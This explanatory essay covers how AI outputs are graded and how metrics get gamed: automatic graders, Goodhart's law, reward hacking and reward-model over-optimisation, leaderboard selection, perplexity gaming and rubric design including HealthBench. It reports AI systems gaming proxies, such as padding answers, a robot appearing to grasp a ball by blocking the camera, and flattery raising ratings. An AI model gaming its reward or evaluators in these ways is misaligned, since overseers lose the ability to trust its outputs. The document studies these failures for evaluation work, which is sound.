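In April 2026, the research organisation RAND published its study of automatic graders, in which the essay graders were told to treat all steps between grades as equal. Dev and colleagues had five models score individual outputs on four tasks and compared the scores with experts' scores. The graders had rubrics, although the essay rubric only described six overall grades. The error is the average distance from the experts' score as a share of the scale, so an error of 0.134 on the essays is roughly two-thirds of a grade. These are the results for GPT-4.1, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

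| Task | GPT-4.1's error | Non-experts' error |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's attempts to order DNA online | 0.038 (0.019–0.060) | Not tested |
| Responses to harmful requests | 0.098 (0.081–0.115) | Not tested |
| Answers to biology questions | 0.120 (0.086–0.163) | 0.187 (0.156–0.222) |
| School essays | 0.134 (0.117–0.150) | 0.159 (0.135–0.182) |

The lowest error any model achieved ranged from 0.04 to 0.12, depending on the task. (The study's discussion gives the first figure as 0.4, but its tables give 0.04.) An average error like this treats every step on the scale as equal. Like percentage agreement, it can also look good simply because most of the experts' scores are close together.

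The comparison with people is weak evidence. RAND used three administrative assistants to grade the essays and three research assistants to grade the biology answers. In its most cautious analysis, GPT-4.1's error was 3 percentage points lower than theirs on essays and 1.5 points lower on biology, and only the difference on essays was statistically significant. RAND calculated that the essay test was too small to reliably detect differences under about 3.5 points. None of these graders was an expert, so the study doesn't show that a model can replace an experienced teacher or a biologist.

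The difference in cost is much clearer. GPT-4.1 graded 47 essays in 10 seconds for about $0.19, while a person took five hours and cost $300. More elaborate methods were often less accurate. Splitting the guidance on harmful requests into weighted sub-criteria raised GPT-4.1's error from 0.098 to 0.235. All five models are now old, and newer ones may grade better.

No More Marking has tested model judges on paired comparisons of children's writing. Schools Week reported that in an early trial with 5,251 pupils in their first year of secondary school, the AI agreed with 81% of 3,640 human decisions. In April 2026, the company's education director and chief executive, Christodoulou and Wheadon, reviewed a year of such work in *The black box of AI assessment*. They report that two people choose the same piece of creative writing about 85% of the time, and that the AI agrees with people 82% to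 83% of the time. Corrected for chance, these figures correspond to a kappa of about 0.70 between people and 0.65 between people and the AI.

Christodoulou and Wheadon add that the AI's scores rise with age along the expected curve, and that pupils' results correlate from one session to the next about as well under AI judges as under human ones. Both findings suggest that the scores measure something stable, but a program that only counted words might produce them too, because older children write more and a child who writes a lot one term will probably do so the next. The AI's agreement with human choices is better evidence of validity.

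No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* attributes all the really big disagreements between the AI and human judges, across nearly 200,000 pieces, to human error. In the biggest, a piece in bad handwriting turned out to be good once the AI had transcribed it. The company sells the service and decided for itself which side was wrong, so an independent review would be more convincing. Human slips, such as pressing the wrong button, partly cancel out over many comparisons, but a consistent bias in the AI would not. Christodoulou and Wheadon acknowledge that the AI still struggles with writing unlike its training data, so people make 10% of the judgements in their system, enough for human judges to see every piece twice.

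### What one overall number leaves out

Li and colleagues imagine one model that gives accurate but terse answers and another that is less accurate but writes long, well-formatted ones. They say that the question of which is better "is not one dimensional". Even if the two models had the same rating, or each won half of their comparisons, a hospital and a greeting-card company should choose differently. A single score builds in a fixed trade-off between accuracy and style, usually one that nobody chose deliberately.

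Judges who give a single overall rating may also weigh qualities against each other badly. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. It proposes scoring each quality separately, which considerably improved the judgements of models, especially on factual accuracy, but didn't significantly improve those of crowdworkers.

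Scoring each criterion separately stops helping once someone combines the scores. In Yang and colleagues' method, judges choose the better answer on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that wins on most of these criteria wins overall. An answer that recommends a fatal dose could lose on accuracy and still win overall if it won on the other four criteria.

Separate scores also leave out the reasons a written critique would give. Christodoulou partly makes up for this by reading the best essays, the weakest essays and the essays with the biggest disagreements after every assessment, which is how she found out about the wrong buttons and the bad handwriting.

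## How metrics come to be gamed

Suppose a clinic reads a few hundred of its chatbot's answers and finds that the longer ones are usually more complete. The clinic adopts length as a score, and the developer trains the chatbot to raise that score. The answers get longer, but mostly through repetition. This is metric gaming, because the score rises but the quality it was meant to measure doesn't. It doesn't require bad intentions, and the developer may believe the answers have improved.

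### Error, overfitting and cheating

A metric can be wrong without anyone gaming it, as when a word-matching metric wrongly gives a low score to "This patient must avoid aspirin". Errors like this partly cancel out over many outputs. But if someone generates many outputs and keeps the highest-scoring ones, the errors no longer cancel out, because those outputs tend to be the ones the metric overrates.

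Overfitting means doing well on the examples used in development and worse on new ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes it as a special case of the same problem, in which the proxy is the score on a limited sample and the goal is to do well in general. Testing on new examples reveals overfitting, but not every kind of gaming. For example, a chatbot that has learned to pad its answers to raise its score will do the same on new examples and score just as well.

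Cheating is a deliberate breach of the rules. Around 1970, a school programme in Texarkana, in the southern United States, paid contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the pupils the answers to the final test. They argued that raising scores on that test was the agreed goal, but most people considered the teaching scandalous. A teacher who just spent less time on subjects the test didn't cover would be gaming the score without cheating.

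### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known statement of the problem comes from the economist Charles Goodhart. In his 1975 paper *Problems of Monetary Management*, he reviewed a new approach to monetary policy that the UK authorities had adopted in 1971, whose results he called "troublesome and at times unhappy". His law is that any pattern seen in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

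Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the law concerns genuine regularities that depend on the institutions of the time, not coincidences. In the clinic's first few hundred answers, longer answers did tend to be more complete, but only because nobody was trying to produce long answers.

Most people know a shorter version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern used this wording in *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 paper about audits of British universities.

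The psychologist Donald Campbell stated a similar law, which may be older. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes both. Campbell held that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more it will attract "corruption pressures" and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". With the second claim he went further than Goodhart, since he held that the work gets worse as well as the measurement. One of his examples came from Soviet industry, where a nail factory made the largest nails when planners set its target by weight and the smallest when they set it by number. He admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal.

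### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which optimising a metric can break its connection with the goal.

**Regressional** Goodhart is the effect of selecting on a score that contains random error. Suppose the true quality of a set of essays averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10, and each grade adds a random error with the same standard deviation. An essay with a grade of 80 is probably both good and lucky. If quality and error both follow bell curves and the errors average zero, a formula in Gao and colleagues' paper gives its expected quality:

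expected quality = average + (grade − average) × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)

The expected quality is therefore 50 + 30 × 100 ÷ 200, or 65. If 80 were the average of two independent grades, the variance of the error would halve and the expected quality would be 70. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact metric can avoid this effect. The effect is fairly harmless here because an essay with a higher grade is still likely to be better.

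Rare but very large errors are more dangerous. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect of over-optimising a metric depends on how often the metric and the goal differ by an extreme amount. They call Goodhart's law "weak" when over-optimising is merely useless for the goal and "strong" when it is harmful. In the romanised Telugu test, for example, an unchanged copy of the English text got a perfect score. A developer who generated many answers and kept the highest-scoring ones would have collected English sentences.

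**Extremal** Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes outputs beyond the range in which anyone checked the metric. Gao and colleagues give the example of a scoring model trained only on answers in which greater length meant higher quality. It will keep rewarding length after more text stops helping. They had seen this in optimised models, which wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

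**Causal** Goodhart occurs when a metric is correlated with the goal but raising the metric doesn't advance the goal. An answer that contains more information tends to be both longer and better. Padding makes an answer longer without adding information, so even a little of it doesn't make the answer better. A team can test for this by padding a few answers and asking readers whether they have improved.

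In **adversarial** Goodhart, someone else with different goals games the metric. If a hospital announces that a model judge will choose its supplier, a supplier who knows that many model judges favour headings and lists will put them in every answer. Manheim and Garrabrant call it a "cobra effect" when the reward itself creates the motive. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them.

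These mechanisms often occur together but need different remedies. Averaging more grades reduces random error, but it won't help with padding if all the graders like long answers.

### A model with two qualities

A simple mathematical model shows how a good metric can become a bad one. A writer has ten units of effort to divide between covering a subject fully (c) and getting the facts right (a). The quality of the result is √c + √a, so each extra unit of effort on either task helps less than the one before. The metric measures only coverage, √c.

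| Effort on coverage | Effort on accuracy | Metric | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.00 | 3.16 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Until the writer reaches an even split, moving effort to coverage raises both the metric and quality. After that, the metric keeps rising while quality falls. Moving all the effort to coverage, from a split of 5 and 5 to 10 and 0, raises the metric by 41%, from 2.24 to 3.16, and lowers quality by 29%, from 4.47 to 3.16.

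A validation study might not have predicted this. Suppose a researcher studies writers who differ in how hard they work but always divide their effort evenly. The quality of their work is exactly twice the metric, so the researcher finds a perfect correlation, and a score of 3.16 indicates a quality of 6.32. Once writers aim for a high score, 3.16 can mean a quality of only 3.16, because the correlation depended on how they worked before anyone rewarded the score.

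In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem for jobs that consist of several tasks. If an employer can measure only one task, and the tasks compete for the worker's attention, a stronger reward for the measured task draws effort away from the others. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect what the tests leave out. Holmström and Milgrom showed that the best contract can be a fixed wage, provided the worker will do a reasonable job without a bonus. In the model above, even a tiny bonus for coverage would lead a writer who cares only about money to abandon accuracy.

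A crude measure of the neglected quality can help a lot. If the metric included accuracy at half its proper weight, the highest-scoring split would be 8 and 2. Quality would be 4.24, which recovers about four-fifths of the loss. But this works only if the new measure responds to accuracy. If it counted citations, the writer could raise the score by adding citations without checking any facts.

### Defining reward hacking

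When a model in training games its metric, so that its reward rises while the target quality stalls or falls, researchers call it reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of when it is possible. A policy, written π, is a way of behaving, such as a language model's probability of giving each answer to each prompt. J(π) is the average total reward that the policy earns. A proxy reward and the true reward are "hackable" if there are two available policies, π and π′, for which:

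J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Switching from π to π′ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one, as when the writer moves from an even split to 10 and 0.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth one point to the owner. A proxy that gives a point only for the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom isn't hackable, even though it leaves out the kitchen, because any set of rooms that scores higher than another is worth at least as much to the owner.

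This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time. The proxy scores the first policy higher, 0.5 to 0.4, but the second is worth more to the owner, 1.4 points to 0.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can adopt any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score.

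The result is less worrying than it sounds, because it concerns whether a harmful switch exists, and training might never make that switch. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that it is too strict to be useful, and that a better definition would cover only reasonable proxies and set a threshold for the true reward, below which hacking has occurred. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states this definition formally. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, usually the model before training. Hacking occurs if fully optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under that policy.

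In the two-quality model, the threshold affects what counts as hacking. A writer who goes from 5 and 5 to 10 and 0 ends up with lower quality than at the start, so this is hacking. A lazy writer who starts with 2 and 2 has a quality of 2.83. If a bonus leads this writer to put ten units into coverage and none into accuracy, quality rises to 3.16. The newer definition doesn't count that as hacking, although the writer has stopped checking facts. An evaluator who cares mainly about accuracy would need a stricter threshold.

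### Over-optimising a reward model

Developers often can't ask people to judge every answer a chatbot gives in training, so they collect some human comparisons and train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer. The reward model's score then guides the chatbot's training. Gao and colleagues measured the effects of optimizing too much for this score.

Human judgements were too expensive for the experiment, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. It compared pairs of answers, and the researchers trained each of several smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised answers against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself is trained to write answers with higher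 proxy scores.

With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues found simple formulas for the gold score in terms of d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is a standard measure of how far a model's behaviour has moved from where it started.

- Best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

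In these formulas, α describes the early improvement and β describes how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers worked out this formula from samples of up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully on samples of up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

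Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart, as the answers became unlike any the proxy was trained on. Under the usual assumptions, random error alone would only slow the improvement rather than cause a fall. They also tried a common safeguard, penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point. In their set-up, this had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

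These experiments used models from the GPT-3 era. Some newer methods train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation in them too. Correcting for answer length didn't fix it and may have made it worse, which suggests that length was only one of the features the models exploited.

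Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, showed mathematically that a proxy's errors in ranking the best answers cause most of the harm. As training continues, the model produces more of the answers the proxy ranks highest, so errors in ranking bad answers matter little. In their calculations, a proxy that ranked only the top 10% correctly soon came close to the best possible result, while one that reversed the order at the top led to a collapse. To reduce errors at the top, they refined rubrics by comparing excellent answers with each other.

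Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the effect of the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe neatly. They repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable improvement grew roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is how far the developer lets the model move, measured by the same divergence. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation has nothing left to learn from the data and risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes. Extra data helps slowly. By this formula, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the achievable improvement by only about 41%.

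All of these results share the weakness that an experiment using another model's score as the "true" quality can't detect an answer that would also fool people. Gao and colleagues make this point about their own work. They add that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warn that their formulas might fail for more capable models.

### Submitting many models and publishing one

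A developer can also game a metric by choosing which scores to publish, without changing how it trains a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Chatbot Arena let a small group of companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the study period. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the highest score by about 100 points. On the Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons instead of half.

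Part of such a gain is luck, because the highest of ten noisy scores is usually too high. But luck can't explain all of it if the scores are precise. If ten identical models each had a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus eight points, the luckiest would score only about six points above the average. A gain of 100 points requires either much noisier scores or versions that voters actually like to different degrees. The researchers also submitted models to the real site and found an advantage even when the versions were identical or differed only slightly.

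If the versions do differ, the chosen one may please Arena's voters most, but it may not be the best at anything else. The study also found that Arena showed companies' closed models to voters more often and removed them less often than openly available ones, which gave those companies more data about voters' preferences. It concludes that the result is overfitting to Arena. This was gaming, but the companies weren't cheating, because Arena's policy allowed it. Arena didn't disclose the policy, so readers of the leaderboard couldn't take it into account.

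### Gibberish with a good fluency score

Diffusion language models refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it word by word. Researchers usually score their fluency with generative perplexity, which measures how poorly an older language model, typically GPT-2, predicts the text, so lower scores are better. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) tested this metric with four simple programs that needed no training. The programs assembled text using only statistics about common words and phrases, so the results were incoherent by design.

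On a set of news sentences, one program scored 29.4, while real text scored 56.9 and the best trained model scored 72.1. On web text, another program printed the same list of common words every time and beat all but one of the 12 trained models. Researchers usually check for repetitive output by measuring the variety of words within each text. The table shows this check for web text, and how much each source's texts resemble each other on a scale from 0 to 1.

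| Source | Perplexity (lower is better) | Variety within a text | Similarity between texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real web text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 0.050 |
| CoBit-M, a trained model | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.545 |
| The word list | 19.6 | 5.93 | 1.000 |
| Plaid, a trained model | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.051 |

The word list passed the variety check with the highest score in the study because it consisted of different words. The check couldn't detect that every text was the same.

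Franca and Tong explain the failure with an equation. For texts of a fixed length, the logarithm of the perplexity is proportional to

H(G) + D(G‖R)

where H(G) is the variety of everything the generator writes and D(G‖R) is how far its writing differs from what the scoring model expects. A developer can lower the total by making the text more realistic or by making it less varied. The best possible score goes to a generator that always writes the one passage that the scoring model finds most predictable.

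Nobody would publish a word list as a language model, so the programs show only that the metric can fail. The results for CoBit-M are more worrying. It had the best perplexity of any trained model on web text but ranked last among those models on measures that compare a whole collection of generated texts with real ones. When Franca and Tong ran it with more steps, its perplexity improved, but its texts became more alike and less like real writing. A developer who chose the number of steps by perplexity would have unintentionally made the model worse.

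### Can people's judgement be gamed too?

Having someone read the outputs catches some gaming. Any reader would reject the word list at once, and three of the four model judges in Franca and Tong's study ranked all four programs below every trained model. But a reader's verdict is also a proxy, and training can exploit it. Gao and colleagues and Skalse and colleagues both mention an early experiment in which a robot was supposed to learn from human feedback to grasp a ball. It learned to put its hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. The equivalent in text is a wrong answer that looks right to someone who can't check it.

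Length is the best-documented example of a feature that can raise ratings without making an answer better, as Li and colleagues' analysis of Arena's votes showed. Flattery can also raise ratings when users rate their own conversations, as OpenAI found with the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025. Confidence may raise them for a different reason, because people can notice it even when they can't check the answer. For example, a parent who doesn't know the right dose for a child can't judge the number but can tell whether the answer sounds sure. If the parent's rating is used as the reward in training, a confident wrong answer can score higher than a hesitant correct one.

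*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive outputs are to typical users. This goes beyond its main evidence, the selective publication and unequal access to data reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Those findings show that companies can tune models to voters' preferences, but voters may still reward accuracy when they can recognise it.

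A written critique is harder to game than a vote. A critic who has to quote the faulty passage and check it against a source will catch an invented study that a hurried voter would be impressed by. Critics can also change what they look for once they recognize a trick, whereas a metric stays the same until someone rewrites it. This protection depends on critics having the time and knowledge to check, and those who don't may simply praise the polish.

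Careful critics can miss a loss of variety if they judge one text at a time. Franca and Tong point out that the average score of a set of texts cannot exceed the score of the best one. A generator could therefore get its highest possible average from any human or machine judge by repeating its best story. The researcher whose model named every boy Joe noticed this only because she had read several of its stories together.

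Qualitative assessment therefore prevents some kinds of gaming, but a judgement put into words can still be gamed. It also matters whether anyone is trying to influence the judgement. Campbell similarly compared voting and census figures in Chicago. Voting had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few, yet people trusted the census more, and he thought they were right. Votes had always affected jobs, money and power, while until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions.

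Collecting new judgements during training helps too. Gao and colleagues calculated that, under some simplifying assumptions, retraining the reward model k times on new human feedback raises the final gold score by β × d × log k. Retraining reduces the damage from answers unlike any the reward model has seen, but not the effect of random error. It also can't correct a mistake that the people giving the feedback keep making. A team that trains on its experts' verdicts should therefore have other experts check the result and keep those experts' verdicts out of training.

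## How a rubric is built

A rubric is a written set of criteria, usually weighted, that a person or model uses to judge an output. The people who write it decide what a good answer needs before grading starts, and readers can later see which criteria each answer met. Evaluators also use checklists, sets of principles and learned reward models, which differ from rubrics mainly in how explicitly they state their criteria.

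A checklist usually doesn't show which items matter most, so simply counting the ticks gives "tells the patient to call an ambulance" the same value as "uses short paragraphs". Principles such as "be honest" and "avoid harm" cover many more situations but don't specify what would satisfy them in a particular answer. Someone applying "avoid harm" to a question about cough medicine has to interpret it, and a rubric puts that interpretation in writing. A learned reward model, like the ones Gao and colleagues over-optimised, has no written criteria. Its standards come from thousands of comparisons and are stored only as numbers, so nobody can read them or correct them one at a time.

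These categories overlap in practice. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe their own weighted rubrics as "checklist-style supervision".

### Rubrics in education

Rubrics come from schools, where teachers wanted marks to depend less on who gave them. In 1961, Diederich and colleagues found that essay readers fell into five groups, which cared most about ideas, form, style, mechanics and wording respectively. Diederich later turned such qualities into a scoring scale that gave ideas and organisation more weight than spelling and punctuation. Some historians of writing assessment trace the modern rubric to that work.

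Teachers distinguish analytic rubrics from holistic ones. With an analytic rubric, the grader judges each criterion separately and then combines the results. A holistic rubric describes the whole piece of work at each level, for example "argues clearly but offers thin evidence", and the grader picks the description that fits best. RAND's essay graders used a holistic rubric with six levels.

A holistic rubric is quicker to use and lets the grader consider how qualities affect each other. But the resulting grade doesn't show what to fix, and an essay may fit one level for its ideas and another for its organisation. An analytic rubric shows where an essay lost points, but it assumes that the separate scores add up to the quality of the whole. Sadler's test of whether a set of criteria is sufficient is one way to check that assumption.

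Most recent rubrics for AI outputs are analytic, partly because a model judge can check dozens of small criteria cheaply. But RAND found with its sub-criteria for harmful requests that more detail isn't always better.

### A worked example

Suppose a man with flu asks a chatbot how much paracetamol he can take. A doctor writes four criteria, and a judge applies them to two answers.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
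|---|---|---|---|
| States the adult maximum of eight 500 mg tablets in 24 hours | +5 | Met | Met |
| Says to wait at least four hours between doses | +3 | Met | Met |
| Suggests rest and plenty of fluids | +2 | Not met | Met |
| Says he can add a cold remedy containing paracetamol to the full dose | −4 | Not met | Met |
| Total points | | 8 | 6 |

The usual scoring formula is:

score = points for all the criteria met, including penalties ÷ the highest possible positive total

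The highest possible total is 10, so A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.6. If the doctor deletes the penalty, B scores 1.0 and ranks above A, even though following B's advice could damage the man's liver.

The size of the penalty matters too. B earns two more positive points than A, so a penalty of 2 would produce a tie and a penalty of 1 would leave B ahead. Even with a penalty of 4, an answer that gave only the daily maximum would score 0.5 and lose to B, though it is much safer. If no amount of good advice should make up for the dangerous claim, the doctor needs a rule separate from the point total, such as failing any answer that makes that claim.

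Some rubrics award points for avoiding a fault instead of deducting them for committing it. Suppose the doctor replaces the penalty with "doesn't suggest adding a cold remedy that contains paracetamol", worth 4 points. The maximum becomes 14, so A scores 12/14, or 0.86, and B scores 10/14, or 0.71. The order is the same but the gap is smaller. A blank reply, which would score zero under the original rubric, would now score 0.29 because it avoids the fault.

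Rubric writers also have to word criteria about faults consistently. Among the samples that Gunjal and colleagues published, one "pitfall" criterion describes a fault and another describes avoiding a fault, so "met" means that the response has the fault in the first case but avoids it in the second.

### HealthBench

The best-known rubric benchmark for AI is HealthBench, which OpenAI developed in 2025 with 262 physicians from 60 countries. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version for the UK government's testing software, the benchmark contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own rubric, and more than 48,000 criteria in total. The conversations cover 26 medical specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

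Physicians wrote the criteria and gave each one between −10 and +10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) quotes two of them. An answer earns 7 points if it "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections" and loses 8 if it "Recommends a double-dose of warfarin after missing a dose". About 30% of the criteria in the paper's sample describe content to avoid.

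The model under test writes the next reply in the conversation. A judge model receives the conversation, the reply and a single criterion, and decides whether the reply meets it. The judge repeats this for every criterion, and a conversation often has 10 to 20 of them. A program adds up the points and divides by the highest possible total, as in the paracetamol example. One reply can score below zero, but the program limits the final average to between 0 and 1.

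Each criterion also belongs to one of five groups, so a developer can see where a model loses points. Completeness accounts for 39% of the criteria, accuracy for 33%, awareness of context for 16%, communication for 8% and following instructions for 4%. Awareness of context includes asking for missing information. The conversations fall into seven themes, including emergencies, uncertainty and health care in places with few resources.

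OpenAI also defined two smaller versions. HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 difficult conversations. HealthBench Consensus uses 3,671 conversations and only 34 criteria, which cover critical behaviours that physicians strongly agree on.

Physicians scored only 0.13 when they wrote replies without AI. The rubrics reward an answer for covering many points, and a doctor who types a short reply will miss most of them, so the low score doesn't mean their medical advice was equally poor. Agnoli and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own study of Google's search summaries, which are shorter than the chatbot replies the rubrics were designed for. Longer summaries scored slightly higher, with a correlation of 0.14 between length and score.

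Physicians who had help from OpenAI's September 2024 models scored 0.31. Physicians who had help from the April 2025 models scored 0.48, almost the same as the 0.49 those models scored on their own. By this measure, physicians no longer improved on the newer models' work.

### General or specific criteria

A general criterion such as "contains no factual errors" applies to any answer, so an evaluator can write it once and use it to compare all outputs. The evaluator can also write a criterion for a single task, to check for the error that matters most in answers to that question.

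Agnoli and colleagues show why criteria written for a specific question are worth having. In September 2026 they entered 3,611 HealthBench questions into Google and had GPT-4.1 grade the AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above the search results. Where the rubric included the general criterion about factual errors, 93.4% of the summaries passed it. But for 2,065 questions, physicians had named a particular false or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the summaries for those questions contained at least one such claim. One named error was suggesting blood tests every two weeks for a drug that could become toxic within days. Among summaries that had passed the general check, 28% contained an error that a specific criterion caught.

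GPT-4.1 judged both kinds of criteria, so it either missed errors when it had no description of them or reported errors that weren't there when it had one. The first seems more likely, because finding an unnamed error in a 283-word medical text takes more knowledge than recognising one that a physician has described. A physician would still need to read a sample of the flagged summaries to confirm this.

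The summaries met 91% of the general accuracy and completeness criteria but only 43% of the specific ones. Part of that gap must come from the specific criteria being more demanding. Still, the summaries would have scored much higher on a rubric of only general criteria than they did on the rubrics physicians wrote for each question.

Specific criteria take a lot of work to write. Writing the prompts and rubrics for the 101 tasks in *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took more than 2,800 hours of human work, or nearly 28 hours per task. Nobody can reuse such a rubric for a new question. It also catches only the errors its writers foresaw, so it makes sense to keep some general criteria to catch others, as HealthBench does.

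### ResearchRubrics and the wording of criteria

ResearchRubrics tests "deep research" agents, which search the web and write long reports. Its prompts range from historical analysis to consumer questions, and each prompt has 20 to 43 criteria, for a total of 2,593. One person drafted each prompt and its rubric, a second reviewed them until both people were satisfied, and a third made final changes. Sharma and colleagues call these people experts, meaning that they had a strong scientific or technical background and worked on familiar topics, not that they specialized in each subject.

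Many criteria cover things that the prompt doesn't request but an informed reader would expect. For example, an explanation of a medical treatment should mention side effects. Among the agents tested, all from 2025, Google's scored 67.7%, OpenAI's 66.4% and Perplexity's 56.6%. They had most trouble with these unstated requirements and with combining information from several sources, which together made up 45% to 50% of their failures.

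A good criterion contains one requirement. If a criterion is "states the maximum dose and the time between doses", graders will disagree about an answer that gives only the dose. Splitting it in two removes the problem but gives graders more to check, and careless splitting can penalize one omission twice. Gunjal and colleagues print a rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. It awards 5 of its 22 positive points for using the standard formula and 3 more for showing the same calculation. A doctor who recommended the right dose without showing the arithmetic would lose at least 8 points.

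Criteria should also describe something a grader can point to in the text. Two people may have different ideas of a "clear" or "insightful" answer, but they can usually agree on whether it "names two symptoms that mean the patient should go to hospital". Qi and colleagues found that vague terms are among the most common defects in published rubrics.

Sharma and colleagues tested how wording affects agreement between people and model judges. Nine people graded the agents' reports, and three models graded them too. The researchers measured agreement with macro-F1, which many studies of rubrics use. For each possible verdict, such as "met", they calculated:

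F1 = 2 × TP ÷ (2 × TP + FP + FN)

For each verdict, TP is the number of times the judge gave it correctly, FP the number of times the judge gave it wrongly, and FN the number of times the judge should have given it but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average F1 over all the verdicts. It penalizes judges that always give the most common verdict. If 20 of 100 criteria are met and a judge marks every one "not met", it is right 80% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.44.

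Adding short examples to the criteria, such as the name of a relevant study or policy, raised macro-F1 for met-or-unmet verdicts by 1.2 to 2.8 points out of 100. Having a language model rewrite the criteria with extra qualifications and examples lowered it by 19 to 22 points. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the rewriting shifted the criteria's meaning and emphasis. The experiment gives a strong reason not to let a model rewrite criteria that people have already agreed on, though it doesn't show that models can't write good criteria from scratch.

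Observable wording also has a drawback. A criterion that requires "two side effects" is easy to grade, but an answer can satisfy it by naming two trivial ones. The easier a criterion is to check, the more likely it is to be only a proxy for what its author cares about. This matters a great deal once a model is trained on the criterion.

### Partial credit and weights

Judges can mark each criterion as met or unmet, or give partial credit. ResearchRubrics does both. With partial credit, a partly satisfied criterion earns half its points, and a partly committed fault receives half the penalty. The stricter version counts partial satisfaction as failure, which lowered the score of Google's agent from 67.7% to 61.5% and that of Perplexity's from 56.6% to 48.7%. The ranking of the three agents didn't change.

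Model judges agreed with people much better when the verdict was either met or unmet (macro-F1 between 0.72 and 0.76) than when there was also a middle option for partial credit (between 0.53 and 0.57). Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without distinguishing better between reports. Some of the drop is expected, because if all verdicts were equally common, random guessing would score about 0.50 with two options and about 0.33 with three. Met or unmet is still the better default, and an author who wants to reward partial success can often split the criterion into smaller ones.

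Some criteria matter more than others, so rubrics give them different weights. In ResearchRubrics, the weights range from −5 to +5. Criteria worth 4 or 5 points are mandatory, meaning a report is fundamentally flawed without them, while those worth 3 or less are optional. Weights of −4 and −5 mark errors serious enough to make the report harmful or invalidate its reasoning.

A weighted sum still lets minor strengths make up for a major failure. Two optional criteria worth 3 points each together outweigh a mandatory one worth 5. Sharma and colleagues point out that a score of 60% could mean either dangerous gaps or a sound report that lacks polish. Publishing the share of mandatory criteria met alongside the total would let a buyer distinguish between the two.

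The weights are usually judgement calls. Nobody has measured whether recommending fluids is worth exactly two-fifths as much as stating the maximum dose. An author can test whether the choice of weights matters by rescoring with other reasonable ones. If two systems swap places when one weight changes from 5 to 4, their order depends on a choice that nobody can firmly defend.

### Using rubric scores to train models

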